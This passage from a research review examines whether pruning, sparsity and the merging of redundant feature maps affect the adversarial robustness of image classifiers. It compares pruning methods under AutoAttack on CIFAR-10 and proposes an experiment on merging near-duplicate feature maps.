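Many pruning papers measured robustness with PGD, which can overestimate it. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) classified 26 pruning methods for robust networks and retested 11 of them with AutoAttack at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the original papers' PGD results were 1.7 to 6.4 points higher than the AutoAttack results at the same or similar sparsity. These gaps are larger than many of the differences between pruned and full networks.

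HYDRA, one of the methods compared, gives every weight an importance score, learned by minimizing the loss on adversarial images. It then removes the lowest-scoring weights and continues adversarial training. HARP also learns how much to remove from each layer. RADMM is the method of Ye and colleagues. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Full network | 90% of single weights removed | 99% of single weights removed | 50% structured pruning | 90% structured pruning |
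|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 46.92% | 43.34% | 38.80% | – | – |
| HARP | 49.48% | 45.40% | 45.50% | 42.73% | 41.59% |
| RADMM | 44.42% | 43.68% | 37.21% | 42.68% | 37.30% |
| TwinRep | – | 42.93% | 36.10% | 45.58% | 44.30% |
| Flying Bird | – | 46.49% | 42.02% | – | – |

Every pruned network that had a full network for comparison was less robust than the full one, which contradicts the idea that removing surplus weights generally improves robustness. The size of the loss varied widely. RADMM lost only 1.7 points at 50% structured pruning, similar to the loss Ye and colleagues reported after removing half the channels. HARP lost 6.8 points at 50% but only another 1.1 points by 90%. A shortage of filter banks is unlikely to produce this pattern, so HARP's pruning or retraining procedure may have caused much of the initial loss.

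TwinRep, which prunes during training, did better when it removed whole filter banks than when it removed individual weights. Increasing structured pruning from 50% to 90% reduced its robustness by only 1.3 points. Without an unpruned network for comparison, it is unclear how much robustness it had already lost at 50% pruning.

Adversarial retraining seems to be important. The PwoA method instead trains the pruned network to imitate the original robust one. At 90% structured pruning, clean accuracy fell from 81.30% to 76.41%, and robust accuracy fell much further, from 49.48% to 28.56%. This pattern would be expected if the missing filter banks had protected the network. But imitation may be a poor way to restore robustness, because even when single weights were pruned, PwoA's robust accuracy fell to 28.95% at 99% pruning, while HARP's was 45.50%.

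The share of weights removed from each layer also matters. Piras and colleagues tested the simplest method, which removes the smallest weights. Letting the share differ between layers raised ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 30.04% to 36.98% at 99% sparsity. If some layers have more surplus than others, removing the same share from each will damage the layers with little to spare. This could partly explain why the channel method in Wang and colleagues' experiments did better than their uniform removal of filter banks.

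The ranking of pruning methods also depends on the attack's perturbation budget. When Piras and colleagues removed single weights and varied the budget, HARP was the most robust method at small budgets, Flying Bird usually was near 8/255, and HYDRA was at larger budgets. A comparison at 8/255 alone can therefore miss losses or gains in robustness at other budgets.

### Pruning and suppressing activations without adversarial training

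Some of the strongest claims for sparsity come from standard networks. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* repeatedly removed the smallest third of the remaining weights and retrained on clean images. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, moderate pruning made the networks harder to attack, but heavy pruning made them more vulnerable.

Compression could reduce robustness before clean accuracy fell. An earlier compression method had removed 99.07% of the weights from one published LeNet-5 for MNIST. The compressed network's accuracy under a single-step attack was 67.91%, compared with 78.87% for the full network, and the average ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool it fell from 2.72 to 1.74. These tests did not include PGD or AutoAttack, so the gains at moderate sparsity may not hold under stronger attacks. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) similarly reports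 that naive compression can reduce robustness, while methods that take robustness into account can preserve it.

Other methods suppress activations and leave the weights in place. One method described in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* removes activations that occur only on adversarial images. Another switches activations off at random. According to Chen and colleagues, later work found that the random method's apparent robustness came from misleading gradients.

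*Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* also penalized activations directly. In LeNet-5, the penalty raised the share of inactive units among those feeding the last layer from 51% to 98%, and accuracy under a single-step attack rose from 73.9% to 77.3%. With a stronger penalty, 99.6% of the units were inactive and accuracy fell to 67.4%. Some units were therefore dispensable, but the experiment does not show that they were copies of other units, because a penalty can switch off a unit with a unique but weak signal and leave two strong copies active.

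### Merging the repeated maps

The direct way to test the value of copies is to merge them. Suppose that one feature map F₂ is always c times another map F₁, and that the next layer multiplies them by v₁ and v₂. For 1×1 filters, the combined contribution is

$$v_1F_1 + v_2F_2 = (v_1 + c\,v_2)\,F_1$$

The same holds for larger filters, where v₁ and v₂ stand for whole filters. If we delete F₂ and adjust the filter that takes F₁'s output as input, the network still computes exactly the same function. Without this adjustment, pruning can make a redundant copy look important, as with the two identical units whose weights were 5 and −4.

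In practice, redundant maps are only approximate copies of each other. If two maps have a cosine similarity of s, replacing one with the best multiple of the other leaves an error of √(1 − s²) relative to the length of the replaced map. At the threshold of 0.95 that Carletti and colleagues use, the error is 31%. It falls to 14% at 0.99 and 4.5% at 0.999. Many maps that count as redundant could therefore differ in ways that matter. Two maps may also match on one image but not on another, or on clean images but not under attack.

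Neither Carletti and colleagues nor the researchers in the pruning studies described here merged the maps. The pruning criteria that Piras and colleagues describe rank weights or filter banks by measures such as size, gradient or importance to the loss, without comparing maps for similarity. It is unclear how much robustness a network would lose if it kept only one map from each cluster.

The experiment would merge feature maps that stay nearly proportional to each other on both clean and adversarial images, then measure clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack before any retraining. If only accuracy under AutoAttack fell, the small differences between the copies would have been protective. If neither fell, the copies would be surplus, and one could test whether they had also been taking up useful capacity by giving the freed channels new random filters and resuming adversarial training.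 They had been if this network became more accurate than a control network that received the same additional training with its copies left in place.
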